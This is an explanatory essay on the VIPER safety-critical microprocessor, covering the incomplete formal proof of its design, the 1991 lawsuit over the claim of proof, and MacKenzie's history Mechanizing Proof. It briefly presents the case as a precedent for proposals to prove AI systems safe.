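# The VIPER chip dispute, MacKenzie's Mechanizing Proof and provably safe AI

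## What was the VIPER chip, and what did its makers say they had proved?

VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, was a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for equipment whose failure could kill people. In *The fangs of the VIPER* (*Nature*, 1991), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described it as the first microprocessor on the market with a design "claimed to have been proven correct". The proof was incomplete, and in 1991 a firm that held a licence for VIPER technology sued the ministry over it. MacKenzie later covered the dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of proof by and about computers. The dispute is a useful precedent for current proposals to guarantee the safety of AI systems by mathematical proof, because VIPER is a rare example of a product that people bought and sold on the basis of such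 a proof.

### Why anyone would prove a design

An engineer tests a circuit by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. A circuit might, for example, add two 32-bit numbers (numbers with 32 binary digits). Each number has 2^32 possible values, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

A billion tests a second is also optimistic, because engineers do much of their testing before the chip exists, by simulating the design in software, which is slow. Verification Academy's *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, written with the chip designer Arm, puts exhaustive simulation of an operation on two 16-bit numbers at 150 days of computer time. At that rate, testing the 32-bit adder exhaustively would take more than a billion years. So engineers test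 a sample, and sometimes the sample misses an error, such as the division error in the Pentium chip that cost Intel $475 million.

A proof deals with the adder much faster. The simplest adders work the way children do on paper, column by column from the right, with one small circuit for each column. That circuit takes the two digits $a$ and $b$ and the carry $c$ from the previous column, and it delivers a sum digit $s$ and a new carry $c'$. It is correct if

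$$a + b + c = s + 2c'.$$

Each input is 0 or 1, so there are eight cases, and anyone can check them by hand. Now suppose that the first $k$ columns work. Write $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the numbers that the lowest $k$ digits form, $S_k$ for the sum digits so far and $c_k$ for the carry coming out. Then $A_k + B_k = S_k + 2^k c_k$. Adding the next column gives

$$A_{k+1} + B_{k+1} = S_k + 2^k(a + b + c_k) = S_k + 2^k s + 2^{k+1}c_{k+1} = S_{k+1} + 2^{k+1}c_{k+1},$$

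so the first $k+1$ columns work too. With no columns and no carry the statement is trivially true, and it therefore holds for 32 columns, or for any other number. Eight checks and a line of algebra have covered all 2^64 pairs.

A microprocessor is much harder to test than an adder because it has a memory, so its response depends on its internal state as well as on its inputs. VIPER's main registers, which store the numbers it is working on, hold 117 bits in total. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, estimated that an exhaustive test of even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, points out that installing three chips instead of one protects well against one of them breaking down, but not against a design flaw that all three share.

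Formal verification means proving mathematically that a description of a design meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must do. In the strict sense, a formal proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. The adder argument above is the kind of rigorous proof that mathematicians publish and expert readers judge, but it isn't formal because it skips many small steps that any reader will fill in. Writing out every step is tedious and takes enormous space, so people use theorem-proving programs. The most important one for VIPER is HOL (for Higher Order Logic), which Mike Gordon wrote at the University of Cambridge. The user chooses the strategy, and the program carries out the individual inferences.

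However rigorous it is, a proof of this sort relates two descriptions: a specification of what the designer intended and a model of the chip. Avra Cohn, the Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the VIPER proofs with HOL, insisted on this point (Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*). Logic doesn't apply to the intention itself or to the physical chip, so no proof can show that either description is accurate. The algebra for the adder stays true if a wire on the real chip is broken. It also stays true if the customer wanted the circuit to stop when a sum was too big for 32 digits, but the engineer who wrote the specification didn't think to ask.

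### A small chip that stops when in doubt

The laboratory was the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) at Malvern in England. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed the chip, with Cullyer leading the team. RSRE had worked on formal methods for software for some 15 years and turned to hardware only in 1983, according to Kershaw's foreword to Brock and Hunt's *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), a review that NASA commissioned from a Texas firm.

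VIPER's makers built it because they feared accidents. MacKenzie describes Cullyer as worried that computers might cause catastrophes, and Brock and Hunt say the ministry believed computer errors had already killed people and would kill more. Kershaw could point to at least one apparent case, in which a faulty program controlled a hospital machine for dispensing drugs. He also argued that most serious accidents come from human error, so a computer that people could trust with an aircraft or a reactor might prevent many of them. In 1986 the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development, which advised the UK Cabinet Office, suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people.

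*Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL* (Pygott, 1990) lists VIPER's intended uses as arming weapons, "fly by wire" aircraft controls and nuclear reactor instruments. The team thought ordinary chips unfit for such work. Cullyer, in *Hardware integrity*, complained that manufacturers documented their instruction sets imprecisely and kept changing popular chips while they were on sale, so two chips with the same part number could behave differently. Ordinary chips were also far too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

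VIPER is unusual mostly for what its designers left out. It has three 32-bit general registers, a 20-bit program counter that holds the address of the next instruction, and a single one-bit flag. Conventional processors of the time had six or more flags, and Kershaw reckoned that each one doubled the effort of verifying a program. VIPER has no floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of handling fractions, because the results are inexact and therefore hard to verify. The first version cannot multiply or divide because there was no room on the chip.

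It also has no ordinary interrupts. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop its current task and respond to a device. Because an interrupt can arrive at almost any moment, anyone reasoning about the program has to allow for it almost everywhere. A VIPER program instead checks at set points whether each device needs attention.

VIPER stops if a signed addition or subtraction gives a result too large for 32 bits, whereas a conventional processor sets a flag and goes on to the next instruction. VIPER then signals an error and stays stopped until something outside resets it. It does the same if it encounters an illegal instruction or if the memory fails to respond within 63 clock cycles. Kershaw reasoned that the other processors in a system can outvote a stopped one, or a simpler back-up can take over, whereas a processor that carries on with a grossly wrong number may corrupt everything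 around it.

### Four descriptions and the links between them

VIPER was small, but the methods of the 1980s still could not prove in one step that its several thousand logic cells did what the instruction set specified. The team therefore described the chip four times, in increasing detail, and planned to prove that each description agreed with the one before it.

| Description | What it covers | Who was to link it to the description above |
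|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | What each instruction does to memory and the visible registers | (top of the chain) |
| Major-state machine | The phases through which each instruction passes, such as fetching it or reading from memory | RSRE by hand, then Cambridge with HOL |
| Block model | The main components, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them | Cambridge with HOL |
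| Gate level | The logic gates from which the chip is made | RSRE, by a simulation method called "intelligent exhaustion" |

RSRE wanted machine-checked proofs for the upper links but felt it lacked the experience to produce them, so in 1986 it contracted Gordon's group at Cambridge, where Cohn did the work. The manufacturers derived the gate-level designs from the block model. If all three links hold, the gates do what the top-level specification says, but nothing follows about the gates if any link is missing.

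Cullyer and Pygott (1985), in *Hardware Proofs Using LCF-LSM and ELLA*, demonstrated the whole procedure on a toy example, a counter that holds a number from 0 to 63. Two control lines make it keep the number, load a new one, add 1 or add 2. The specification gives only the result of each command. The second description, which corresponds to VIPER's major-state machine, gives the steps that produce the result, including that the counter adds 2 by adding 1 twice. To link the two, Cullyer and Pygott listed all four routes through the phases and showed by algebra that each ends with the number the specification requires. They then compared the block diagram with the second description one phase at a time, and did all of this work by hand.

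For the last link they used a different method, called intelligent exhaustion. One component of the counter picks one of two six-bit words according to a selector line. It has 13 inputs and so 8,192 input combinations, which is few enough to test them all, but testing every combination would be hopeless for larger components. Intelligent exhaustion uses the fact that each output bit should depend only on the selector and on one bit of the chosen word. The engineer sets all the other inputs to a special value meaning "unknown" and runs four tests for each output bit, 24 in total. If the gates do depend on an input that the engineer thought irrelevant, the output is indeterminate and the test fails. The 24 tests are therefore as good as the full 8,192, provided that together they cover every combination. This is easy to see for a component this small, but somebody has to prove it for a whole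 microprocessor.

### What the makers claimed

The published claims come in two wordings, and they differ in more than style.

The first claim is about the design. In *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* (May 1987), Cullyer and Pygott said they had used formal methods to "prove that the gate-level realisations conform to a top-level specification". MacKenzie notes that the paper made clear that part of the chain from specification to gates was unfinished. The passage Cohn quotes from a 1988 VIPER newsletter article, as promotional material, has no such reservation: "the gate-level logic design has been proven to conform to this specification".

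The second wording is about the chip. Charter Technologies was the small English firm that marketed VIPER's development tools and later brought the lawsuit. In a December 1987 brochure, it told buyers that no earlier microprocessor on the market had come with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". According to Cohn, the same sentence appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium that RSRE itself held in September 1988, so the claim was not only Charter's.

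Taken literally, the second claim cannot be true of VIPER or any other chip, because a chip is not a description. The designers knew this. Kershaw wrote in his November 1987 report that an actual device can only be tested, since physical things break down with age or damage and mathematical proof has no meaning for them. He claimed instead that the design implies the specification. Cohn was inclined to excuse "the chip" as perhaps just loose wording, but she worried about how a buyer would understand it. Someone choosing a processor for a reactor might well take it to mean that the device could not fail through bad design.

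The claim about the design is the more serious of the two, because it could have been true. It asserts a relation between two documents, and a reader who has both can check each link between them. RSRE's wording of this claim changed over time. *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (Kershaw, 1989) went further than the 1987 paper and stated that "a complete chain of proof exists" between the gate-level designs and the specification. By June 1990, Pygott was describing the chain of proofs as "an attempt" to show that the implementations were correct. Pygott's description was the accurate one, because the chain was incomplete.

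## Which parts of the VIPER proof existed, and which were missing?

Of the three planned links, only the one between the top-level specification and the major-state machine got a finished machine-checked proof. That proof did not cover VIPER's arithmetic, and after the plan changed it no longer connected to anything further down the chain. Cohn stopped partway through a proof about the block model, and RSRE relied on simulation for the gates.

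### The phases of an instruction

Cullyer made the first attempt by hand, in an RSRE report of January 1986, and wrongly concluded that the major-state machine did what the specification required. Brock and Hunt recount that Cohn found several errors in the major-state machine when she translated it and the specification into HOL. One was in the fetch phase, in which VIPER reads the next instruction from memory into its instruction register and should stop if that instruction is illegal. The major-state description checked the register's previous contents instead of the instruction just fetched, so a machine that worked this way would start executing an illegal instruction and test it only at the next fetch. The real chips did not have this fault, because RSRE had invented the major-state machine for the proof and nobody built chips from it. Brock and Hunt took Cullyer's mistaken proof as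 a good argument for checking proofs by machine.

In *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor*, Cohn (1987) then used a mechanical proof to link the corrected descriptions. The proof took her six months and more than a million elementary inferences. RSRE had written a separate function for each phase, so she first had to combine them into one and add a notion of time, with one tick for each step from phase to phase. She then worked out the cumulative effect of the phases for every type of instruction and proved that it equalled the effect in the top-level specification. She also proved that she had covered every possible sequence of phases.

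The comparison also exposed an error in the top-level specification. A conditional jump should take effect only if VIPER's flag has the right value. If the jump led to an illegal address, VIPER stopped in the specification whatever the flag's value, whereas in the major-state machine it checked the flag first and stopped only if it was going to jump. According to Pygott, the second behaviour was closer to what the designers had intended, so they changed the specification. Cohn's work in HOL could reveal that the two descriptions disagreed, but only the designers could decide which was wrong.

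Cohn thought the finished proof did not ensure very much. It depends only on the order in which things happen. The same expression stands for the arithmetic unit in both descriptions, so the HOL proof does not depend on what the unit computes and would still go through if the unit subtracted when it should add.

### The block model

Cohn next had to link the major-state machine to the block model. She gave this up for technical reasons and tried instead to link the top-level specification directly to the block model. No later proof therefore built on the finished one, which Brock and Hunt call "only of historical interest".

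The block model does describe VIPER's arithmetic, but RSRE had not written the whole model in a formal language. It gave formulas for the output of each component and a drawing of how the components were connected. Cohn had to combine the two into a single mathematical function, partly by guesswork, for example from two lines having the same name. In her first version she swapped two line names and derived results that looked plausible but described the wrong machine. She found the mistake late, by unsystematic inspection. RSRE's designers caught another of her errors, a typing mistake, because they queried the results that followed from it.

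She then derived what each type of instruction does to the block model's registers, and proved that no type was missing. This took several million elementary inferences. She now had two formulas for each type of instruction, one from the specification and one from the block model, and still had to prove them equal.

Cohn never finished the proof. *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) describes it as partially completed, and its status had not changed when Brock and Hunt wrote their review. They report three reasons why it was left incomplete. Resources were limited, and the research value of the result would not have justified the effort. Nobody had yet developed a theory of bit strings in HOL, which was needed to compare the formulas. It might also have taken detailed knowledge of the design to see why some of the formulas should agree. Cohn gave her formulas to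 RSRE, where the designers read through them and found no obvious errors. Many of the results looked right to her, but she described others, in particular the additions, subtractions and comparisons, as "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

### An obvious sum that nobody proved

Brock and Hunt print the two formulas for an addition, and the difference between them is small enough to show with 4-bit words. VIPER stores negative numbers in two's complement, in which the leftmost digit of a 4-bit word counts as −8 instead of 8. So 1101 means −3 as a signed word and 13 as an unsigned one. Sign extension adds one copy of the leftmost digit on the left, which lengthens the word without changing its signed value.

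In the block model, VIPER adds the words as they stand and keeps the last four digits:

$$1101 + 0110 = 10011 \rightarrow 0011.$$

In the top-level specification, it sign-extends both words first:

$$11101 + 00110 = 100011 \rightarrow 0011.$$

The result is always the same. Sign-extending an $n$-digit word adds either 0 or $2^n$ to its unsigned value, so the two sums can differ only by a multiple of $2^n$. Such a difference does not change the last $n$ digits, because they are the remainder after division by $2^n$.

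Brock and Hunt agree that this equality is fairly "obvious", but a formal proof still requires deriving it. The HOL formulas convert words into numbers, numbers into words and words into lists of digits, so somebody first has to prove general lemmas about these conversions, such as the fact that cutting off the leading digits leaves the remainder. Those lemmas were the missing theory of bit strings. There was reason to insist on them even for a sum like this one, because other pairs of formulas were much harder to compare by eye, and Cullyer's hand proof had looked convincing too.

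Even with the lemmas, Cohn would have proved only that the two calculations agree. Brock and Hunt point out that nobody had formally shown either of them to be addition of integers, signed or unsigned. This matters because VIPER has to stop when a signed sum is too large. Its specification detects this by comparing two neighbouring digits of the extended sum, which for 4-bit words are the fourth and fifth from the right. For −3 + 6 the extended sum is 100011, where both digits are 0, so there is no overflow, and the result, 3, fits in four digits. For 5 + 6 it is 001011, where the two digits differ, which signals overflow, and 11 is more than 7, the largest signed number that four digits can hold. Pygott went through the possible combinations of signs and argued that the rule always works, but he called the argument informal. HOL had no negative integers when RSRE wrote the specification,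 so the designers couldn't state the natural definition of overflow in HOL.

### The gates

RSRE checked the gates using intelligent exhaustion, the method that sets irrelevant inputs to "unknown". Its simulations revealed errors in the manufacturers' first designs that Pygott said would have been "virtually impossible to find by simulation" of the usual kind.

RSRE ran more than 6,000 test patterns on VIPER but, according to Brock and Hunt, never proved that they covered every case. A simple program can check that a set of patterns covers all combinations of inputs. Checking that the tests cover every output is harder, because different outputs may need different sets of patterns. If the specification covers only some inputs, someone also has to state exactly which ones matter and prove that the tests include them all.

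Arithmetic is worse, because so few of the inputs are irrelevant. Take the final carry of an adder with $n$ columns. If both leftmost digits are 1 there is a carry, and if both are 0 there is none, so each of these cases needs one test with all the other inputs unknown. But the leftmost digits can also differ, in two ways, and then the answer depends on the carry from the columns to the right. The engineer must run all the tests for the shorter adder twice. Writing $T(n)$ for the number of tests,

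$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 2, \qquad T(0) = 2,$$

which gives $T(n) = 2^{n+2} - 2$. Four columns need 62 tests and 32 columns about 17 billion.

RSRE therefore treated the arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices, plus logic to pass carries between them, and exhaustively tested only the slices. It had ordinary engineering arguments, but no proof, that the slices together made a correct 32-bit unit. Cohn assumed a complete 32-bit unit when analysing the block model.

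The project also used several languages that no formal theory connected, so nobody could prove the translations between them correct. RSRE ran its simulations in ELLA, a language for describing and simulating hardware, and somebody had translated the ELLA block model by hand into the logical language from which HOL developed. The manufacturers' designs were in proprietary languages and also had to be translated into ELLA. The HOL work nevertheless took as axioms what RSRE had checked only in ELLA. Kershaw considered the change of language an easy step for such a simple chip. In his paper in the proceedings of an August 1990 NASA workshop, however, he said that most of the project's problems had arisen at the interfaces between different formalisms (Butler (1990), in *NASA Formal Methods Workshop 1990*).

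### The reviewers' verdict and Kershaw's reply

Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers and the Cambridge team in April 1989. Their report dates from 1990, and NASA published it in July 1991. Brock and Hunt concluded that engineers had verified VIPER in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks, but that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They set at least four conditions for a satisfactory proof:

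- a more rigorous method than intelligent exhaustion for the gates
- a formal proof that the sliced arithmetic unit matches the block model
- the completion of Cohn's proof about the block model
- a specification that defines integers and the operations on them.

The reviewers had a competing interest, since their firm, Computational Logic, was developing its own verified processors. They compare VIPER with one of these, the FM8502, throughout the report, mostly to VIPER's disadvantage. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because by their own account nobody had yet translated the FM8502 into a manufacturer's design language. Their verdict doesn't depend on the comparison, though. Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had already written in 1989 that, as far as she knew, nobody had formally proved anything about VIPER at or near the gate level.

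Kershaw, the project leader, replied in a foreword to the report. He accepted that the proof was incomplete in several areas to do with the meaning of computer arithmetic, and he did not repeat his earlier statement that a complete chain of proof existed. He said, however, that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips had made the team confident that the implementation was correct. He also thought intelligent exhaustion was sound in principle, because it should never accept a wrong circuit, though it sometimes rejects a correct one. But the method depended too much on human diligence, so RSRE had replaced it with a program called NODEN.

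NODEN compares a block's specification with its gates automatically. At the NASA workshop, Pygott and Kershaw presented an example in which NODEN checked a three-bit counter they had deliberately miswired. The program listed the wrong outputs and the input values that caused them. In August 1989 RSRE used NODEN to recheck VIPER 1A, a later version of the chip that works in pairs. According to Kershaw, this confirmed the whole design except for the circuits that compare the two processors' signals, which had too many inputs for the program. The recheck answers much of the criticism of the 6,000 patterns, but the proof above the block model was still unfinished. NODEN also had its own specification language, so the translation problem remained.

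### What later work filled in

One of the missing proofs came from Cambridge in 1993. Wong (1993), in *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU*, used HOL to prove that an arithmetic unit made of 4-bit slices gives the same results as the 32-bit function for all thirteen of its operations. This was essentially the second of Brock and Hunt's conditions. The two reviewers had presented similar work of their own at a workshop in July 1989 (Hunt and Brock (1989), in *The Verification of a Bit-slice ALU*), so such a proof was already possible with the methods of the time.

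Phillip Windley thought Cohn's direct route from the specification to the block model produced too many cases, each about a very large formula. Windley (1990), in *Generic Interpreters and Microprocessor Verification*, proposed inserting intermediate levels and proving the common part of the argument once for all of them. He wanted a master's student to be able to verify VIPER in six months. Arora, Leung and colleagues (1993), including Windley, described a related project in *Report on the UCD Microcoded Viper Verification Project*. That project used a microcoded VIPER, in which small internal programs carry out the instructions, so a proof for it would not automatically apply to RSRE's block model. Windley (1995), in *Formal modeling and verification of microprocessors*, still called every processor verification up to then "a virtuoso performance". Nobody seems to have completed Cohn's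 original proof.

More work could also have extended the specification, which left out several of VIPER's safety features. It didn't cover what happens when an operator resets the chip, outside hardware forces it to stop or the memory fails to respond in time. Modelling a time-out would have required a notion of time and of unpredictable outside events, and in 1985 RSRE did not feel confident enough to attempt this. Brock and Hunt report that the FM8502's designers had modelled both. The designers added an input, which they called an oracle, to represent whatever the outside world might do, and proved the processor correct for arbitrary memory delays.

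Because of these omissions, Cohn had to assume that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction, that the time-out counter is not already at its maximum when the instruction starts, and that no error signal is present. A formal theorem states such assumptions explicitly, but Cohn worried that advertisements and other informal summaries would leave them out. Even a complete proof of the block model would not have ruled out a chip that reset itself wrongly.

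### What no proof can reach

Wong could link the slices to the whole arithmetic unit because he had a formal description of each. The designers' intention and the physical chip cannot be linked in this way because, as Cohn had insisted, they are not descriptions. The conditional jump shows how a mismatch between intention and specification can still be found. Two descriptions conflicted, so the designers had to ask themselves what they wanted. If they had made the same mistake in both descriptions, the proof would have succeeded and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

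The physical chips were even further from Cohn's proofs. They were already in production when Cambridge began work on the major-state machine, and RSRE's manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents than Cohn did. That is probably why the chips did not contain the errors she found, but they could have contained others that were not in her documents. The block model also leaves out gate layout, electrical effects and timing, where she thought undetected errors were especially likely. Clearer specifications and more realistic models can reduce both risks, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want and measure whether the chip behaves like the model.

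The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more general version of this argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (September 1988). He argued that a theorem about an abstract machine can be certain because the axioms define the machine. A physical machine does what its materials and surroundings cause it to do, so any claim about its behaviour rests on observation and could turn out false. One can prove only that the machine will behave in a certain way if it obeys the axioms. Fetzer applied this to programs as well, since a running program is also a physical process. Kershaw cited him in the foreword but applied the point only to hardware, which he contrasted with software.

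Fetzer's argument is right about certainty, but it applies equally to every chip, so it cannot explain what was wrong with VIPER in particular. It also doesn't make proofs useless. Schürmann's *Logosphere* slides quote John Harrison of Intel as saying that formal verification was becoming more important in the hardware industry. Cohn's unfinished proof was about two documents, and Fetzer's argument gives no reason why nobody could have finished it.

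## Why did the claim of proof lead to a lawsuit, and what did MacKenzie conclude?

The gaps in VIPER's proof led to a High Court lawsuit because several firms had invested in the chip while Cohn was still working on the proof, and because hardly anyone bought the chip.

### From licence to liquidation

During 1987 and 1988 two large electronics firms, Ferranti and Marconi, agreed to make prototype chips. They used different manufacturing processes, so a fault in one process was unlikely to affect both versions. Charter Technologies, of Worcester, did most of the selling, under a licence dating from January 1988. It contracted to sell and support RSRE's software tools for VIPER, and it bought the rights to a prototyping system through Defence Technology Enterprises, a firm set up to turn defence research into products.

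In her report on the block model, Cohn warned that the claims for VIPER were misleading. RSRE received the report in May 1988, but Charter later said that it did not see it until mid-1989. RSRE seems to have largely disregarded the warning, since it was still advertising a proof about "the chip" at its symposium that September. A year later Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, met Cullyer, who had left RSRE for a university chair, and the VIPER team heard about Brock and Hunt's review. Cullyer had repeatedly handwritten "agreed" in the margin of the draft review that arrived by fax from Texas.

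VIPER was selling badly by then, for reasons that had little to do with proof. According to MacKenzie, potential users preferred familiar microprocessors with known bugs to a new chip with new software, and VIPER was too simple and slow for many jobs. Government policy barred the ministry from requiring anyone to use it. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project and one civil project (a control system for railway crossings in Australia) had adopted VIPER.

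Teknis International Railroad Systems, the Australian customer, was the first to threaten legal action. The Adelaide company had been working with VIPER for 18 months on a project worth 12 million Australian dollars when it learned of the critical reports. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening to sue for misrepresentation and might also act against Charter. Windley (1990) passed the article on to HOL users in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Marconi, which had no commercial orders for the chip, was holding back too. It had wanted to discuss what anyone could guarantee about VIPER, but the ministry had cancelled the meeting. The ministry told the magazine that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

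Charter first tried to recover its losses informally, then went to members of parliament and the press, and in January 1991 sued the ministry in the High Court. It alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, in English law a false statement of fact that leads someone into a contract. The ministry contested this, but its defence is confidential. It could have pointed out that Charter had printed the claim in its own brochure a month before it got the licence, and that VIPER's poor sales had other causes. Charter could have replied that it got the claim from RSRE, and that it would never have licensed a slow, unfamiliar chip without it.

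Charter went into liquidation before the case could come to trial, so no court ever ruled on whether VIPER's makers had proved their design, or on what a proof is. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, records that the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked in June 1991 whether the liquidators had approached the ministry, and that they had not.

### The ministry's case

The ministry gave its fullest public answer on 23 May 1991, while the lawsuit was under way. Dalyell had asked, among other things, whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for any death caused by a VIPER design error in the ministry's own systems. Kenneth Carlisle, a junior defence minister, replied that this would depend on "the relevant legal considerations". He acknowledged that theoreticians disagreed about how far VIPER had been formally proved correct, but he did not want the debate to obscure RSRE's achievement.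 According to Hansard (1991), he called VIPER the first microchip designed to a formal mathematical specification. He also said that its design had been documented and tested more rigorously than that of any other microprocessor on the market, and that nobody had found an error in it.

Much of this was fair. MacKenzie, who had no reason to flatter the ministry, also wrote that the chips had no known bug and that the design had received an unprecedented amount of checking. The errors found during the project don't contradict Carlisle's statement either. Cohn's were in documents, not in the chips, and RSRE's simulations caught the others in the manufacturers' first drafts.

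Still, a chip can be free of errors without anyone having proved it, and Charter was suing over the proof. The ministry had also told *Computer Weekly* that no VIPER chip was known to have failed, but this was weaker evidence than it sounded, because very few were in use and Carlisle confirmed that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems contained one. In the same article the ministry said that "an unremitting search for weakness must continue". That is sensible for any chip, but hard to reconcile with a complete proof that the gates meet the specification.

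### Two meanings of "proof"

In 1987, before the lawsuit, MacKenzie and two colleagues, Pelaez and Fleck, predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. They drew on the work of the historian Judith Grabiner, who had shown that nineteenth-century mathematicians such as Cauchy rejected arguments that their eighteenth-century predecessors had accepted as proofs. They thought that if standards of proof could shift among mathematicians, those standards would certainly come under strain once companies and regulators had money and lives depending on them.

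In an essay in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie argued that the dispute involved two meanings of "proof". One was formal proof, the standard by which Brock and Hunt judged VIPER, and the other was the rigorous argument of ordinary mathematics. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) suggested that formal proof draws its authority from logic, while rigorous argument draws its authority from mathematics.

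After the lawsuit ended, Martyn Thomas, head of the software firm Praxis, defended VIPER using the second meaning of proof. He argued that if only formal derivations count, most of mathematics is unproven. He said the ordinary "social" processes by which people come to accept a proof were "good enough for mathematicians, and good enough for me". Thomas had some connection to the project, since his firm had taken over support for ELLA, the RSRE language in which the VIPER team ran its simulations, as Jones and Thomas (2020) recall in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*.

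He was right about mathematics, but his point probably doesn't justify the claim that VIPER was proved correct. Even a rigorous argument has to be written down, and for the additions and comparisons in the block model there was only the designers' reading of Cohn's formulas. No mathematical journal would accept that as a proof that the formulas agree. A judge might therefore have found for Charter on this point without choosing between the two meanings of "proof", so the case supports the 1987 prediction less strongly than MacKenzie suggests.

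### The attack of 1979

Thomas's remark about social processes echoes a much older dispute. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that verification could never give people confidence in programs the way proofs give them confidence in theorems. They said mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it in other work. A formal derivation cannot be the reason, they argued, because nobody has ever produced one for almost all theorems. Colleagues can still take a long time to find a mistake. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

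On this view, program verifications cannot go through any such process because they are too long and dull to read. De Millo and his co-authors describe how an American and a Japanese group of topologists obtained contradictory results by complicated calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each badly wanted to. The Japanese group gave way only when a third group's proof supported the Americans. A bored programmer would presumably be even less likely than these motivated experts to find an error in a long calculation.

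Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, answered an earlier, 1977 version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He conceded that communication is essential to mathematics and that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but he denied that proofs about programs have to be long. He called the paper's suggestion of 66 lines of proof for each line of program a caricature, and pointed out that researchers were exchanging short and elegant proofs. Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, who replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, later said that the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions. In his view, it had compared a reasonable kind of engineering without any verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

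Dijkstra's answer does little to defend Cohn's proofs, which took millions of inferences. They need a different defence, which is that only a small core of the HOL program can create theorems. A sceptic can therefore examine that core and the statement of the theorem, and let the machine check the individual steps.

VIPER gives some support to each side. Cohn discovered by using HOL that Cullyer's readable hand proof was wrong, but it was RSRE's designers, not HOL, who caught her own typing mistake in the block model. VIPER is also a counterexample to the claim that nobody will bother to scrutinise a verification, since Cohn, Brock and Hunt all did so in detail. NASA paid for one of the reviews, so the interest came from the chip's possible uses rather than the beauty of the proof.

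According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the 1979 paper also led to less funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, admitted to mixed feelings about the paper but stood by one of its questions: "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

### Defence Standard 00-55

When Carlisle told Parliament about a debate among theoreticians, his own ministry had already taken a side in it. On 5 April 1991 it issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, its rules for buying safety-critical software. The standard defined both formal proof and rigorous argument, and ranked formal proof higher. Because formal proof takes so much of skilled people's time, the ministry also allowed rigorous argument as a lower level of assurance, but called it "no substitute". The standard covered software, so it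 did not apply to VIPER's design, but it would have been awkward for the ministry to defend VIPER in court using the looser meaning of proof.

The rule had been contentious from the start. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft came out the next month, and Jones and Thomas report that several defence companies tried to have it withdrawn. The Ministry of Defence still made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters land on naval ships. In August 1997 the full version, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), replaced the interim one and kept the requirement for formal methods.

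The ministry then retreated, and in the third issue it recommended civil standards instead, including IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for software whose failure would be most dangerous, but does not require them. According to Jones and Thomas, large European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to change this. A companion standard, 00-56, changed in a similar way. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* explains that by the fourth issue of 00-56, contractors had to give a structured argument, with diverse evidence, that a system was safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. A formal proof can be part of that argument, but it no longer ranks above all other evidence.

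Jones and Thomas mention one motive for resisting proof even if it works. When Britain's air traffic control company was considering a system that would come with formal proofs, someone at a meeting objected that the regulator might then always demand such strong evidence.

### *Mechanizing Proof*

MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* devotes a chapter to VIPER and places the dispute in a much longer history, from the 1950s to the late 1990s, of using computers to prove theorems and using proof to check computers. It opens with an evening in October 1960 when the North American early warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. MacKenzie and his colleagues interviewed dozens of people, including Dijkstra and De Millo. He also describes how the US National Security Agency paid for proofs that its systems would not leak secrets.

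The closest parallel to VIPER in the book is the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch proved it in 1976 by reducing it to 1,936 map configurations and having a computer check them. Many mathematicians were uneasy because no person could follow the whole argument. Appel and Haken replied that in a proof this long and computational, a human checker is more likely to make a mistake than a machine. However, the software researcher Alex Groce recounts in his review of the book that an earlier computer-aided proof of the theorem failed when a second run of the program gave a different answer.

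According to Penguin Random House's (2004) summary of the book, MacKenzie concludes that our culture now has two ideals of proof, the human and the mechanized, and that mechanizing proof does not remove the need to trust "our collective human judgment". VIPER supports this conclusion. The designers had to decide what their specification should say, and people had to notice that advertisements for the chip promised more than Cohn had proved. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025), who was Cohn's colleague at Cambridge, considers her attention to exaggerated claims the most useful kind of criticism and prefers it to Fetzer's general argument about physical machines.

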